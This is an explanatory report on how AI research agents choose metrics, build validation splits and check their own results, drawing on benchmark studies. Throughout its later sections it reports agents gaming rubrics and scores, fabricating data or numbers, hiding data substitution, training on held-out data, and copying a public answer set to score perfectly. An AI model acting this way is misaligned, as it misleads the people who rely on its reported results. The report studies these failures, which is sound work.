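AI4AI-Bench tests what agents do with a proxy that someone else chose. The run that decides their score starts only after they have stopped work. Chi and colleagues put all ten tasks on one scale, where 0 is a model with no information about the task, 0.1 is the result of the repository's original code and 1.0 is a perfect score. A submission halfway between the original code and a perfect score gets 0.55. In August 2026, the average over 290 attempts was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 did best of the six models, with 0.250.

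The agent scored below 0.1 in 124 of the 290 attempts. In 19 of these, it left nothing that the evaluator could score. In the other 105, its code ran but produced a worse model than the original code would have. The paper gives no correlation between proxy and final scores, so we cannot tell how often the proxy misled the agent. The table below shows the paper's results beside what each agent could measure. The last column counts the submissions that beat the original code, out of those that received a score.

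| Task | Proxy during the four hours | Final metric | Beat the original code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging image models | Accuracy on 2,000 images | Accuracy on 10,000 images, including those 2,000 | 28 of 28 |
| Pruning a language model | Prediction error on validation text | Prediction error on test text | 27 of 28 |
| Solving box-pushing puzzles | Solve rate on public boards | Solve rate on 512 other boards | 17 of 23 |
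| Training an image generator | Aesthetic score of 64 images | Aesthetic score of 256 images | 17 of 28 |
| Generating molecules | Share that are valid, unique and new | Prediction error on test molecules | 11 of 25 |
| Predicting human preferences | 512 pairs of answers | 2,985 pairs, including those 512 | 8 of 29 |
| Learning from a stronger model | MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems | AIME, a harder mathematics competition | 5 of 25 |

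Agents did badly on the mathematics task, as one would expect when the proxy is a different test from the final metric. They did almost as badly at predicting human preferences, even though the proxy there was a sample of the final metric itself. One submission on that task scored 38.3, when guessing would have scored about 50. Even 512 pairs are enough to reveal a failure that large, so it probably arose during the long training run, after the agent had stopped measuring.

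The top two tasks need no training in their original form, so agents could usually measure something close to the finished model. On those tasks, 55 of 58 attempts beat the original code, compared with just under half on the other eight. Part of the difference must come from how simple the original methods were, since one was a plain average. Still, the difference suggests that how early in training a proxy measures the model can matter as much to the proxy's quality as which test it uses.

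A drop from one metric to another isn't proof of over-optimisation, either. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) studied automated research loops with one metric that guides the search, a second that audits it and a third that no part of the system reads. A system that had never used the second metric showed a similar drop between the second and third to those that had. The paper attributes the drop to quirks of the benchmarks.

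Chi and colleagues also found that, of 263 submissions with a recognisable change, 141 only adjusted how the training ran, such as its length, while 122 changed how the model learned. Submissions that changed how the model learned averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the others, although stronger models were also more likely to make such changes. The paper describes three especially inventive submissions, including the one with the 0.38-second evaluation, and observes that each agent had built a way to measure before it acted, which was uncommon among the 263 submissions.

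### Building a metric from ten examples

An agent whose task has no proxy has to make one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated this in *Who Grades the Grader?* for systems that improve by writing and revising their own skills, which are reusable instructions for a kind of task. Their method starts with many small detectors, each looking for one defect. In the hospital example, one detector might look for drugs that the notes never mention and another for a missing follow-up plan. An evolutionary search tries combinations of detectors and keeps those that agree best with a reference set of ten items of known quality. It also favours combinations that fit the consensus on a larger set of unlabelled outputs. A held-out set, which the search never reads, then provides a check.

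Ten items are very few for a search of this kind. If each were either good or bad, a detector guessing at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten. A search through 1,000 such detectors would have a 62% chance of finding at least one perfect but worthless match. This is why the held-out check matters, and the results support this. When Zhang and colleagues removed the safeguards based on the reference items, the metric collapsed into a detector that detected nothing useful. Removing the evolutionary components did not have that effect.

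The researchers judged the metric by how much improvement it produced. They ran the same skill-writing loop once with the evolved metric and once with the correct answers or, where none existed, the best available rubric. Across programming, database queries and report writing, the evolved metric produced 88–110% of the improvement that the answers or rubric did. For example, if the correct answers raised the success rate by 10 points, the evolved metric would raise it by about 9 to 11.

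This is the best evidence so far that an automated system can build a usable proxy from very little. It is most convincing for programming and database queries, which can be checked against correct answers. Report writing was checked against a rubric, and the evolved skills learned to game it. An independent AI judge revealed this, and changing one detector fixed the problem. A judge that was given the task then rated the new reports above the original ones in 77% of pairs, excluding ties.

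People, or something else outside the loop, still had to choose which task to improve and supply the ten reference items, the held-out items and the independent judge. The ten items also define what counts as quality. If the hospital's doctors chose ten summaries that differed only in accuracy, nothing in them would lead the search to keep a detector for summaries that are too long to read.

Other work has met the same limit. *DecoEvo*, a method that improves a system and its rubric together, starts from the observation that optimisation cannot detect qualities missing from the rubric. Letting the rubric change with the system's score does not solve this by itself, because the score can also rise when the rubric gets easier. *Autorubric* (2026) used a rubric to improve an AI reviewer's instructions, then had a different AI model grade fresh reviews. Scores still rose from 0.58 to 0.74, compared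 with 0.78 for instructions that experts had prepared. This suggests that the improvement was not only a result of the first grader's quirks, but a second grader with the same rubric will miss whatever the rubric leaves out. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) generates metrics for cases where user feedback is too scarce or slow to optimise against, and it also treats human judgement as the standard that the metric should approximate.

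### METR's observations

The most direct observation of a model choosing its metrics badly comes from METR's June 2026 summary of its tests on Claude Mythos 5. METR ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and it solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. On a separate, more open-ended research task, METR saw it "making poor choices around which metrics of success to focus on" and which information to prioritise.

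METR discloses little more than this. It doesn't name the task, say how many times the model attempted it, or give an example of a metric the model chose and a better one it passed over. The model may have picked a proxy that didn't track the target, or a sound proxy for a minor part of the task. A better validity check would help with the first fault but not the second, where the model misjudged what the research was for. Without a human comparison, we also can't tell whether a skilled researcher would have done better in the same time.

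Newer models are stronger, most clearly on tasks whose answers can be checked. In November, METR judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on such tasks. Later that month, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's results on a wider range of work, including longer and more open-ended tasks.

One of the new tasks, designing AI evaluations, is very close to the skill in question. METR's researchers scored the models' designs and did not consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, another task in which the grader has to decide what counts as good.

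This is stronger evidence than the remark about Mythos 5, because experts judged the evaluations directly. The standard is also high, since METR's staff design evaluations for a living and many proposals from human researchers might not be useful to them either. A model could fail to invent an evaluation that METR wants and still choose sensibly between existing proxies, as one agent did when it rejected its own shortcut for ranking image models.

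## How well do agents build and use a validation split?

Strong agents now build and use a validation split fairly well when they work in one long session, and worse when several attempts each set up their own split. The best evidence comes from MLE-bench, where an agent gets labelled data and a named metric but no test scores. In October 2026, Brilliantov and colleagues found that an agent working in a single session on MLE-bench lost about two percentile points by submitting something other than its best candidate. Agents seem to have lost more in 2025, and later work at Meta suggests that inconsistent measurement was the main reason.

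### Which data to hold back

Suppose a clinic has ten labelled scans from each of 500 patients and wants a model that detects a chronic disease. The metric is accuracy, and the hidden test set contains scans of other patients.

The agent first has to decide how much data to hold back. If it sets aside 1,000 scans, it has 4,000 left for training. A larger validation split would give a more precise score but a worse model. Cross-validation eases this trade-off, but every candidate needs several training runs. With five-fold cross-validation, for example, the agent divides the data into five parts, trains five times, leaving out a different part each time, and averages the five scores on the left-out parts.

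The agent also has to decide which scans to hold back for validation. If it chooses at random and each patient has ten scans, almost every validation scan will come from a patient the model has trained on. When a fifth of the scans are held back, the chance that a validation scan's nine companions from the same patient are all held back too is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million.

Because the disease is chronic, a patient's scans all carry the same label, and a model can get the answer right by recognising the patient's anatomy. Suppose model A correctly diagnoses 80% of scans from new patients. It also recognises 70% of scans from patients it trained on, and outputs the label it memorised for them. It scores 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 = 94% on the random split, but will score 80% on the hidden test set.

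This is harmful mainly because the split can inflate some candidates' scores more than others. Suppose model B correctly diagnoses 84% of scans from new patients and recognises only 20% of scans from familiar ones. It scores about 87% on the random split, lower than model A, so the agent submits A even though it is the worse model.

The agent can avoid this by splitting the patients instead of the scans, with 400 patients for training and 100 for validation. More generally, the validation split should differ from the training data in the same way that the hidden test set does. If the test set held further scans of the same 500 patients, a split by patient would make the task look harder than it is. If it held next year's scans, the agent should validate on the most recent scans it has, because clinics replace their scanners and their patients change. If the task description doesn't specify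 which case applies, the agent can often find out by checking whether patient numbers or dates in the unlabelled test file overlap with those in the training data.

### Preprocessing and a common split

Before training, an agent usually prepares the data by rescaling measurements, filling in missing values and choosing which variables to use. It should base each of these steps on the training data alone, then apply them unchanged to the validation data. Using all the data to choose variables can do a lot of harm, though using it to compute an average for rescaling seldom does much.

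Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial data in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 training cases and 10,000 held-out cases, each with 10,000 attributes and a random label, so no model's true accuracy could exceed 50%. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, by at least one standard deviation in each, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier scored over 63% on the held-out cases.

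The extra 13 points come from many small chance correlations. About 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass both checks by chance. On the held-out cases, each one leans towards the right label by about 0.015 on average, against a standard deviation of 1. One such attribute is useless on its own, but across 500 of them the lean adds up to about 7.6, against a standard deviation of √500, or 22.4. The total therefore favours the right label by 0.34 standard deviations, which is enough to be right 63% of the time. Dwork and colleagues note that cross-validation would not have solved the problem, because the same cases would still have been used both to choose the attributes and to test the result.

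Finally, the agent should score all its candidates on the same split. If it tests one model on 100 patients and the next on a different 100, the second may do better because its patients were easier to diagnose. The comparison is even less reliable when the splits differ in quality. Model A might score 94% in an attempt that splits by scan, while model B scores 84% in another that splits by patient. Choosing the highest reported score then tends to favor the attempt whose split inflates scores the most.

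### Noise that good design cannot remove

Even a well-made split gives an imprecise score. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent cases is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 1.3 percentage points at p = 0.8 and n = 1,000. If a model scores 80% on 1,000 validation cases and 78% on 1,000 test cases, the agent has probably done nothing wrong, because the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 1.8 points. Model A's drop from 94% to 80% is nearly eight times that, so chance cannot explain it. Collecting four times as many scans would halve the standard error but would not reduce the 14-point drop.

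The formula also assumes that cases are independent, but ten scans of one patient are not. If the model's results on two scans of the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, then 1,000 scans from 100 patients contain about as much information as 180 independent scans, and the standard error is about 3 points instead of 1.3. An agent that splits correctly by patient but uses the simple formula will trust small improvements too much.

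Picking the best of many noisy scores biases the chosen score upward. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) cites Cawley and Talbot (2010) as showing that the resulting overfitting can be as large as the differences between learning algorithms.

### How often agents submit the wrong candidate

Researchers measure the combined effect of these errors by comparing two ways of choosing among an agent's candidates. Under self-selection, the agent submits the candidate that scored best on its own validation. Under oracle selection, the evaluators choose the candidate that scored best on the hidden test set, which they can only do afterwards. The selection gap is the difference between the two chosen candidates' test scores.

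Even a perfect agent would have a selection gap, because the best of many test scores is partly luck, as with the twenty equally good summarisers. The agent can't use a validation split to predict which candidate will be lucky on the test. This effect is smaller in practice because real candidates tend to fail on the same cases.

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between agents' validation and test scores on 22 MLE-bench competitions. The agents wrote their own five-fold cross-validation code, and the harness submitted the candidate with the best validation score. Submitting the candidate with the best test score instead would have raised the share of attempts that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on how the agent searched. Over 24 hours, the agents' validation scores kept rising while their test scores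 levelled off and even slipped slightly.

The agents' validation scores were still useful. When Toledo and colleagues counted the best of the three candidates with the highest validation scores, instead of only the top one, they recovered about 10 points. A better candidate was often near the top, but the scores were too noisy to rank it first. In another experiment, the agents used the real test score to guide the whole search. For two of the four agents, this did no better than using the test score only for the final choice, which suggests that their own validation scores, though noisy, were good enough to guide the search.

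Those results came mainly from DeepSeek R1, now an old model. Brilliantov and colleagues ran GLM 5.2 for 24 hours on 29 competitions and reported percentiles, the share of human entries the agent beat. They compared one long session with four ways of chaining or combining shorter attempts.

| Method | How each attempt begins | Submitted candidate | Best candidate | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
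| Independent attempts | From nothing | 64.2 | 71.0 | 6.8 |
| UCB1 | From a promising or little-explored attempt | 66.9 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Greedy | From the attempt with the best validation score | 66.2 | 69.0 | 2.8 |
| Chain | From the latest attempt | 64.7 | 66.9 | 2.2 |
| One long session | The agent decides what to do next | 69.3 | 71.2 | 1.9 |

The best candidates from the independent attempts and the long session scored almost the same, at 71.0 and 71.2. But the long session's submissions scored 5.1 points higher, almost entirely because the agent chose better among its candidates. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between the best candidate and the submitted one was 4.3 to 9.6 points for the independent attempts and 0.8 to 3.2 for the long session, and the two intervals do not overlap.

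Percentiles can't be compared with Toledo and colleagues' medal rates, because a small change in score can win or lose a medal. However, Brilliantov and colleagues also give medal rates for the long session on 14 competitions that were neither too easy nor too hard for current models. On these, 55.7% of attempts won medals, and 60.4% would have won them under oracle selection. This 4.7-point gap is about half the smallest gap that Toledo and colleagues found, although the competitions and models differ.

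Brilliantov and colleagues hypothesize that the agent chooses well in the long session because it reuses one validation pipeline, which makes its scores comparable. Independent attempts each use their own split, so the harness has to rank scores that are not on a common scale. If the hypothesis is right, the gap should grow with the number of different validation methods, not simply with the number of submissions, but they did not test this.

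One of their other experiments fits this explanation. They ran three long sessions side by side on the 14 competitions. The best candidate improved by 2.5 points, but the submitted one improved by only 1.3. When they also let the three agents message each other, the gap between the best and submitted candidates grew to almost 10 points. The messages evidently didn't lead the agents to measure candidates in the same way.

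### Attempts to close the gap

Brilliantov and colleagues also tried three remedies for independent attempts, with 12 hours instead of 24. The first added strict validation guidelines to the prompt. In the second, each attempt started from a copy of a simple baseline solution that had a carefully made split. In the third, the harness made the split and hid the validation labels from the agent.

| Remedy | Submitted candidate | Best candidate | Selection gap |
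|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6 | 68.0 | 5.4 |
| Strict guidelines | 63.7 | 67.6 | 3.8 |
| Shared baseline | 61.2 | 63.3 | 2.0 |
| Hidden split made by the harness | 61.6 | 66.0 | 4.5 |

The shared baseline gave the smallest selection gap and the worst submissions. Starting every attempt from the same simple solution made the scores easier to compare but seems to have limited what the agents tried. An agent that produced only one candidate would have no selection gap, so a small gap is useful only if the submission is also good.

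The hidden split didn't improve the submissions, even though the harness made it with the same scripts that had created the benchmark's test sets, so it matched the test set as closely as any split could. Perhaps the agents did no better because they had less data to train on. Brilliantov and colleagues present this split as an upper limit, since in a new project somebody would have to write such a script. All four confidence intervals for the submitted candidates overlap, and the researchers say they can't draw strong conclusions. The guidelines are the most attractive of the three because they require no extra resources and gave the highest average, but that 1.2-point advantage could easily be chance.

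### AIRA2's hidden and consistent evaluation

Meta's AIRA2 gained much more by taking validation away from the agent. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, and up to eight agents, each with its own GPU, work in parallel to modify or combine the better ones. Its predecessors had let agents report their own scores. Hambardzumyan and colleagues, a team that includes many of the 2025 study's researchers, suspected those scores were the real problem.

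Before the search begins, the harness randomly divides the labelled data into three parts. The agents train on 80%. Another 10% guides the search. The harness runs each candidate in a separate container, scores its predictions on this part, and returns the score to the agent but not the labels. The harness uses the last 10% only to choose the final submission, so that part doesn't influence the agents or the search. All candidates and repeated runs use the same split.

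This takes away a fifth of AIRA2's training data, and it doesn't retrain the winning model on the full set. Even so, across 30 MLE-bench competitions it reached an average percentile of 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72 hours, using Gemini 3.0 Pro. Without the protocol, when agents validated their own work, the averages were 56.8 and 56.3, so two more days of computing brought no improvement. The paper's text gives the protocol's effect as 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72, while the averages in its results table differ by 15.0 and 19.7. With either set of figures, the effect is more than twice its standard error, which is roughly 5.5 points.

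An agent's self-reported score can be badly wrong. In a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, or whether they would call it a tie, an agent had to compute log-loss, a measure of prediction error for which 0 is perfect. Its code stored the correct outcomes as text but gave the scoring function the numbers 0, 1 and 2 as the possible labels. The function found no matches and returned 0.0 whatever the model predicted. The search then treated an unremarkable model as its best candidate. A search that relies on this score can never replace the faulty solution, because no later candidate can beat 0.

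Hambardzumyan and colleagues then asked whether agents had been overfitting, that is, fitting their solutions to the particular cases in the validation data. If so, choosing the final submission on the 10% that guided the search should have given worse results than choosing it on the untouched 10%, and the gap should have grown as the search went on. The two choices gave almost the same results, and test performance kept improving under both. The researchers conclude that what had looked like overfitting was evaluation noise, but that true overfitting may still appear when agents get more computing power.

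That conclusion is convincing for these runs, but "noise" here includes lucky splits, changing splits and bugs, which a more careful agent could have avoided, as well as the unavoidable noise in the standard-error formula. The experiment shows that keeping a separate 10% for the final choice made little difference. But it removed several safeguards at once, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the fixed split, the hidden labels or the working scoring code.

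The results probably differ from those of Brilliantov and colleagues' trial because their hidden split had less to correct. The selection gap for their independent attempts was 5.4 points, which is the most that perfect selection could have added. AIRA2 also relied on scores throughout its search, so one false score could misdirect later work. After 24 hours, AIRA2 still had a selection gap of about 4 points, compared with 1.9 for the single session that did its own validation. AIRA2 probably produced many more candidates, which gives oracle selection more chances to benefit from luck. Still, outside validation does not clearly lead to better choices than a strong agent makes alone.

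### Reusing the same validation data

An agent that uses one split for every candidate consults the same cases hundreds of times and risks overfitting to them. Statisticians studied this problem long before AI agents existed. Dwork and colleagues proposed a "reusable holdout", which the analyst can query only through a program. If a result on the training data roughly agrees with the held-out data, the program only confirms that it does. Otherwise, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. On the artificial data described above, this kept the reported accuracy close to the true accuracy.

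In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a similar safeguard for competition leaderboards. The Ladder shows a new score only when a submission beats the competitor's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. With an ordinary leaderboard, the worst-case error grows with the square root of the number of submissions, so going from 100 submissions to 10,000 multiplies it by ten. The same increase raises the Ladder's error bound by only about a quarter.

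Those are worst cases, and overfitting has been much milder in ordinary practice. In the real Kaggle competition that Blum and Hardt examined, the usual leaderboard produced little overfitting. Bertran and colleagues summarise two larger studies from 2019. In the first, Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Models scored lower on the new images, but improvements on the old images largely carried over to the new ones. In the second, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in over a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little sign of serious overfitting.

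Bertran and colleagues studied the same question with agents. They ran Claude Opus on eight datasets, for up to several hundred rounds each, while the harness withheld the validation data and returned only a score. Validation and test results stayed close on all eight. In a second experiment, the harness told the agent only whether each model beat the previous best, and the agent did as well or slightly better.

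Such limited feedback also makes the risk calculable. Suppose the run stops after 50 submissions or seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall among the remaining 49 in about 14 million ways. With the training data and random seeds fixed, each pattern of replies leads to one model, so the agent's seventh improvement must be one of at most 14 million models. The margin of error that covers N possible models is

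ε = √(ln(2N/δ) / 2n),

where n is the number of validation cases and δ is the accepted chance of failure. Bertran and colleagues use 5,000 cases and divide a 5% chance of failure equally among the seven improvements. The margin is then 2.4 percentage points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. Allowing for 14 million possible models only doubles it, because N enters through a logarithm.

The agents overfitted heavily once the researchers gave them direct access to the validation cases and told them to maximise the validation score by any means. Some of these tasks also had smaller validation sets or deliberately wrong labels. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the test result, often because the agent had trained on the validation cases. A new agent given the training data and a short description of the method could not reproduce those gains.

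So repeated scoring seems much less dangerous than access to the labels, at least with validation sets as large as these, which held 5,000 to 50,000 cases on the classification tasks. On MLE-bench, the agent makes its own split, so it has the labels, and only its own care keeps it from training on them. Many competitions there also have far fewer cases.

### Whether the harness should do this instead

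These results support an argument that agents don't need this skill, because a harness can make one split, hide the labels, score every candidate with tested code and choose the submission. A person has to set this up once per task, and the agent can then work alone. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that an agent could even do the set-up, by creating a consistent split from a description of the dataset.

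This argument is largely right when labels and a named metric exist. Outside validation would have prevented the log-loss bug, and a team that runs many agents in parallel needs some common measurement anyway. The argument is weaker for a single strong agent, which loses less than two percentile points on average by relying on its own validation, and outside validation leaves it less data for training.

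Even then, somebody has to choose the right split. AIRA2 splits its data at random, which on the clinic's scans would again put the same patients on both sides. Model A would score 94% on both hidden parts, and the harness would submit it. Hiding the labels wouldn't prevent this, because the model would still have trained on scans from patients who also appear in the hidden parts.

Hiding the labels also doesn't protect a benchmark whose answers are public. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 on the 20 research tasks of AIRS-Bench. The agent beat the published results on 11 tasks, but their audit found problems with 5 of those. On a task about financial documents, the agent had downloaded the original dataset, built a table of the correct answers and scored a perfect 1.0, compared with a published best of 0.78.

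The argument only partly applies when a project starts with no labels or metric, as in the hospital example. The harness has no labels to hide until somebody decides what makes a good summary and pays doctors to judge some. Once the agent has built a metric, the harness could freeze the scoring code, apply it to the same patients every time and keep some patients aside for the final choice. But this wouldn't correct a metric that doesn't track what doctors need.

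## Can agents tell when a number should not be believed?

Agents can often find faults in research when asked, but they doubt their own results less reliably. They have reported scores higher than the data allowed, noticed faults and carried on, and described checks they never ran. Newer models do better, but the best of nine agents in an October 2026 study still failed an integrity check on 4 of its 15 papers.

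### Checks on a surprising score

Suppose the clinic's agent trains a new model and validation accuracy jumps from 80% to 94%. The jump deserves suspicion, because in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, runs that broke the rules were overrepresented among the highest scores.

The agent can start by repeating the run with new random seeds. If the repeats differ by only a point or two, chance in training can't explain a 14-point gain. But the repeats all use the same validation split, so if the split is flawed, the agent will get about 94% every time.

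Repeats also help an agent choose between candidates. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) tested SkillOpt-Lite, a method that repeatedly revises an agent's skills and keeps the revisions that score better. Averaging 16 validation runs per revision, instead of using one, raised the mean final test score from 61.4% to 64.4% and the best version's score from 64.8% to 72.7%. With a single run, the method had been accepting revisions that scored better only by chance.

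A trivial baseline shows how high a score is possible without skill. If 93% of the scans come from healthy patients, a program that always answers "healthy" is 93% accurate, so an agent's 94% is unimpressive.

Shuffling the labels tests whether a model can score well when there is nothing to learn. The agent gives each patient a random label, the same for all ten scans, and repeats the whole process. A model should now score not much above 50% unless the evaluation is flawed. Model A from the previous section, which recognises 70% of the scans from patients it trained on, would still score 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 = 85% on the random split. The agent has to shuffle by patient, because if each scan got its own random label, recognising a patient would no longer help the model and the test would miss the flaw.

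An agent can test its scoring code by scoring predictions it knows are bad. Random guesses would have exposed AIRA2's faulty log-loss, because they too would have scored a perfect 0.

Looking at individual cases can reveal what a model has learned. If the scans of ill patients all have one machine's name printed in the corner, the model may be reading the name. Shuffling the labels would not reveal this, because it also breaks the link between the name and the diagnosis.

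The agent can also compute a second metric that should move with the first. For example, a model that gets better at diagnosis should usually find more of the ill patients. If accuracy rises but the share of ill patients found does not, the model has only improved at recognizing healthy patients, which may be of little use to the clinic.

### Answers left in the files

Brilliantov and colleagues repaired four competitions in MLE-bench, which shows how easily faults can survive in a widely used benchmark. Besides the kidney-image competition, two others gave away answers. In a gesture-recognition competition, the preparation script copied an archive of labelled training data to serve as the test set, so every test sample still contained its correct sequence of gestures. In a competition on locating smartphones precisely, the script deleted the file of true positions but left the reference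 receiver's log, from which those positions came.

A program that copied these answers would score almost perfectly without learning anything, so a high score on these tasks is no evidence of skill. The fourth fault could lower scores instead. In a competition on the interactions between atoms, the script left out the three-dimensional structures of the test molecules, which Kaggle's competitors had received, so a low score there is poor evidence that an agent lacks skill.

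Rerunning with new seeds would not expose the leaked answers, since a copied answer is the same every time. The agent's best check is to open the test files before training. Looking inside one gesture sample would reveal the leak, but the smartphone log is harder to recognize as one because it doesn't look like an answer key. Evaluators can also shuffle the training labels and rerun the agent's final code. If the score is still almost perfect, the program copied the answers, because a model that had learned from the labels would fail.

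MLE-bench's maintainers have documented all four faults but put off correcting them because this would invalidate existing leaderboard scores. Brilliantov and colleagues also used the uncorrected versions when they compared one long session with chained and independent attempts, so leaked answers may have inflated some of those percentiles.

Human researchers make this kind of mistake too. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) cites a count of 648 published papers with leakage across 30 scientific fields. An agent that misses a leak is therefore not necessarily worse than a human researcher.

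### Automated research systems in 2025

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested how two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, handle such problems. Both systems plan experiments, run them and write papers about the results. The researchers invented a task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that neither system could have memorised the answers.

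To detect leakage, researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the validation and test labels, and in half the runs the training labels as well. A model that had learned the rule perfectly would agree with only 80% or 70% of the test labels, so a higher score meant something was wrong. The researchers found no sign that either system had trained on the test data. But The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies of 97% or 100% in 4 of its 20 runs. In those runs it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or with data it had made up, and the resulting papers did not always disclose this.

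The instructions gave the best known result as 80% or 70%, so a perfect score should have been checked. Looking at which data produced it would have exposed the substitution.

Luo and colleagues also asked the systems to choose four of 20 datasets of varying difficulty. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, although the researchers had randomised the order. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels when given the best known score for each dataset, and 18% without those scores.

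In a third test, the systems could report either of two equally valid metrics, one of which the researchers had made less flattering. Neither system seemed to favor the flattering one. However, Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which metric the instructions listed first, and The AI Scientist v2 reported neither in 16 of 40 runs, using other measures instead.

The last test examined how the systems select results to develop or report. The researchers took five candidates from each of 20 projects and reversed their test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. A sound selection would ignore the test scores. After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 picked the candidate with the worst training and validation scores in 49% of trials, up from 0%, and Agent Laboratory did so in 10%, up from 1%. Much of the blame belongs to the systems'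 designers, who let the selection step see the test scores.

A reader would struggle to detect these problems from the finished paper alone. Luo and colleagues asked an AI auditor to identify the faulty projects in a set where half were faulty. It was right 51% of the time when given only the finished paper, which is no better than chance. Adding the logs and code raised its accuracy to 74%, but it also wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects.

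*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found more serious problems. Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carried out experiments on ten machine-learning tasks and produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases. The agent repeatedly made up numbers when its code failed to run.

These models are now old, and some of the faults have become rarer. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT 5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet, in scenarios designed to elicit three of the faults Luo and colleagues had studied. The 63 runs produced no peeking at test data, no cherry-picked metrics and one unsuitable choice of benchmark. Yang and colleagues suggest that models have learned the explicit rules of data science well but are worse at stopping when evidence is missing.

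### Invented numbers and misplaced ones

Longer projects give agents more opportunities to go wrong. For *Into the Unknown*, nine agents each wrote follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, in directions the original scientists had proposed. An AI judge checked the integrity of each submission against its code and logs, and 114 of the 135 failed. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents never passed.

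Agents may still have improved since the 80% figure in *MLR-Bench*, because the new check is strict enough to fail a paper for a single violation, and the tasks and models also differ. The kinds of violation are more informative. In 85 submissions, reported numbers contradicted the agent's own records, while only 2 presented hard-coded results as computed ones. In 23, the agent had used held-out data during development, so this may be more common in long projects than the short scenarios of Yang and colleagues suggest.

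In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) traced 256 numerical claims from 18 of these submissions by hand to find where the unsupported numbers came from. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. For example, an agent might report one seed's accuracy as another's. Such errors can be as misleading as invented numbers, but better record-keeping would prevent many of them.

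Searching the files for a reported number is a poor check, because it accepted 87–95% of the misattributed numbers in the labelled samples. Someone has to establish which run produced the number and whether that is the run the paper describes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues also had a second AI judge grade 30 of the submissions, and it passed twice as many as the first, so the overall failure rate depends heavily on the judge. Both judges ranked the agents' developers in the same order, however.

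### Noticing a fault and carrying on

An agent that reports a bad number may have missed the fault, noticed it and said nothing, or disclosed it without correcting it. The first two cases look the same in a finished paper, so researchers have to read the agent's logs to tell them apart.

*Into the Unknown* examines the logs of 64 submissions. In 58, the agent checked its own work too leniently, usually by failing to notice a problem or to take evidence of one seriously. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned a set of experiments but left four out of the program that launched the runs. It then built its completeness check from the launcher's list instead of the original plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete. The agent trusted that result in later reviews.

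In 34 of the 64 cases, the agent recognised that it had not met a requirement but documented the shortfall or carried on without fixing it. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol saw that its method had missed the sample efficiency target and done worse than the baseline on all three new materials. After trying hard to improve the method, it wrote the paper and reported the limitations. That is honest, and often the right decision for a researcher with a deadline, but these agents had no time limit.

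Yang and colleagues built their 33 scenarios to test what an agent does when it can finish the task only through misconduct. Human annotators read both the report and the log, so they could often distinguish an agent that missed a fault from one that noticed it and kept quiet. Of 231 runs, 15.6% involved explicit misconduct, and another 18.6% were methodologically unsound without amounting to misconduct. These rates don't apply to ordinary research, because every scenario ruled out finishing honestly.

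In one scenario, the model Kimi 2.5 Pro analysed how the speed of a flame changes with pressure. The data contained a sudden jump that contradicted the physics. Kimi noted the jump in its log, split the data at that point and fitted a curve almost perfectly to the clean part. In its report, Kimi presented the jump as evidence of two kinds of combustion and never considered a measurement error.

Three other scenarios tested missing data, one of them with a file that had column headings but no rows. In all three, all seven models generated artificial data instead of reporting that the task was impossible, and they differed only in whether they admitted it. When Yang and colleagues removed the wording that pressed the agent to finish, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%, but the models still generated data just as often.

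Agents sometimes report faults unprompted. *Infinity Machine* (2026), a paper on a self-improving research agent, describes agents that found a crash in the operator's checking program, worked around it and said so. Another agent noticed that two benchmark files were identical. In two of the four incidents in which agents gamed a score, they had described the exploit in their notes or messages before the operator discovered it. These examples don't establish how often agents notice and disclose faults, because nobody knows how many they missed.

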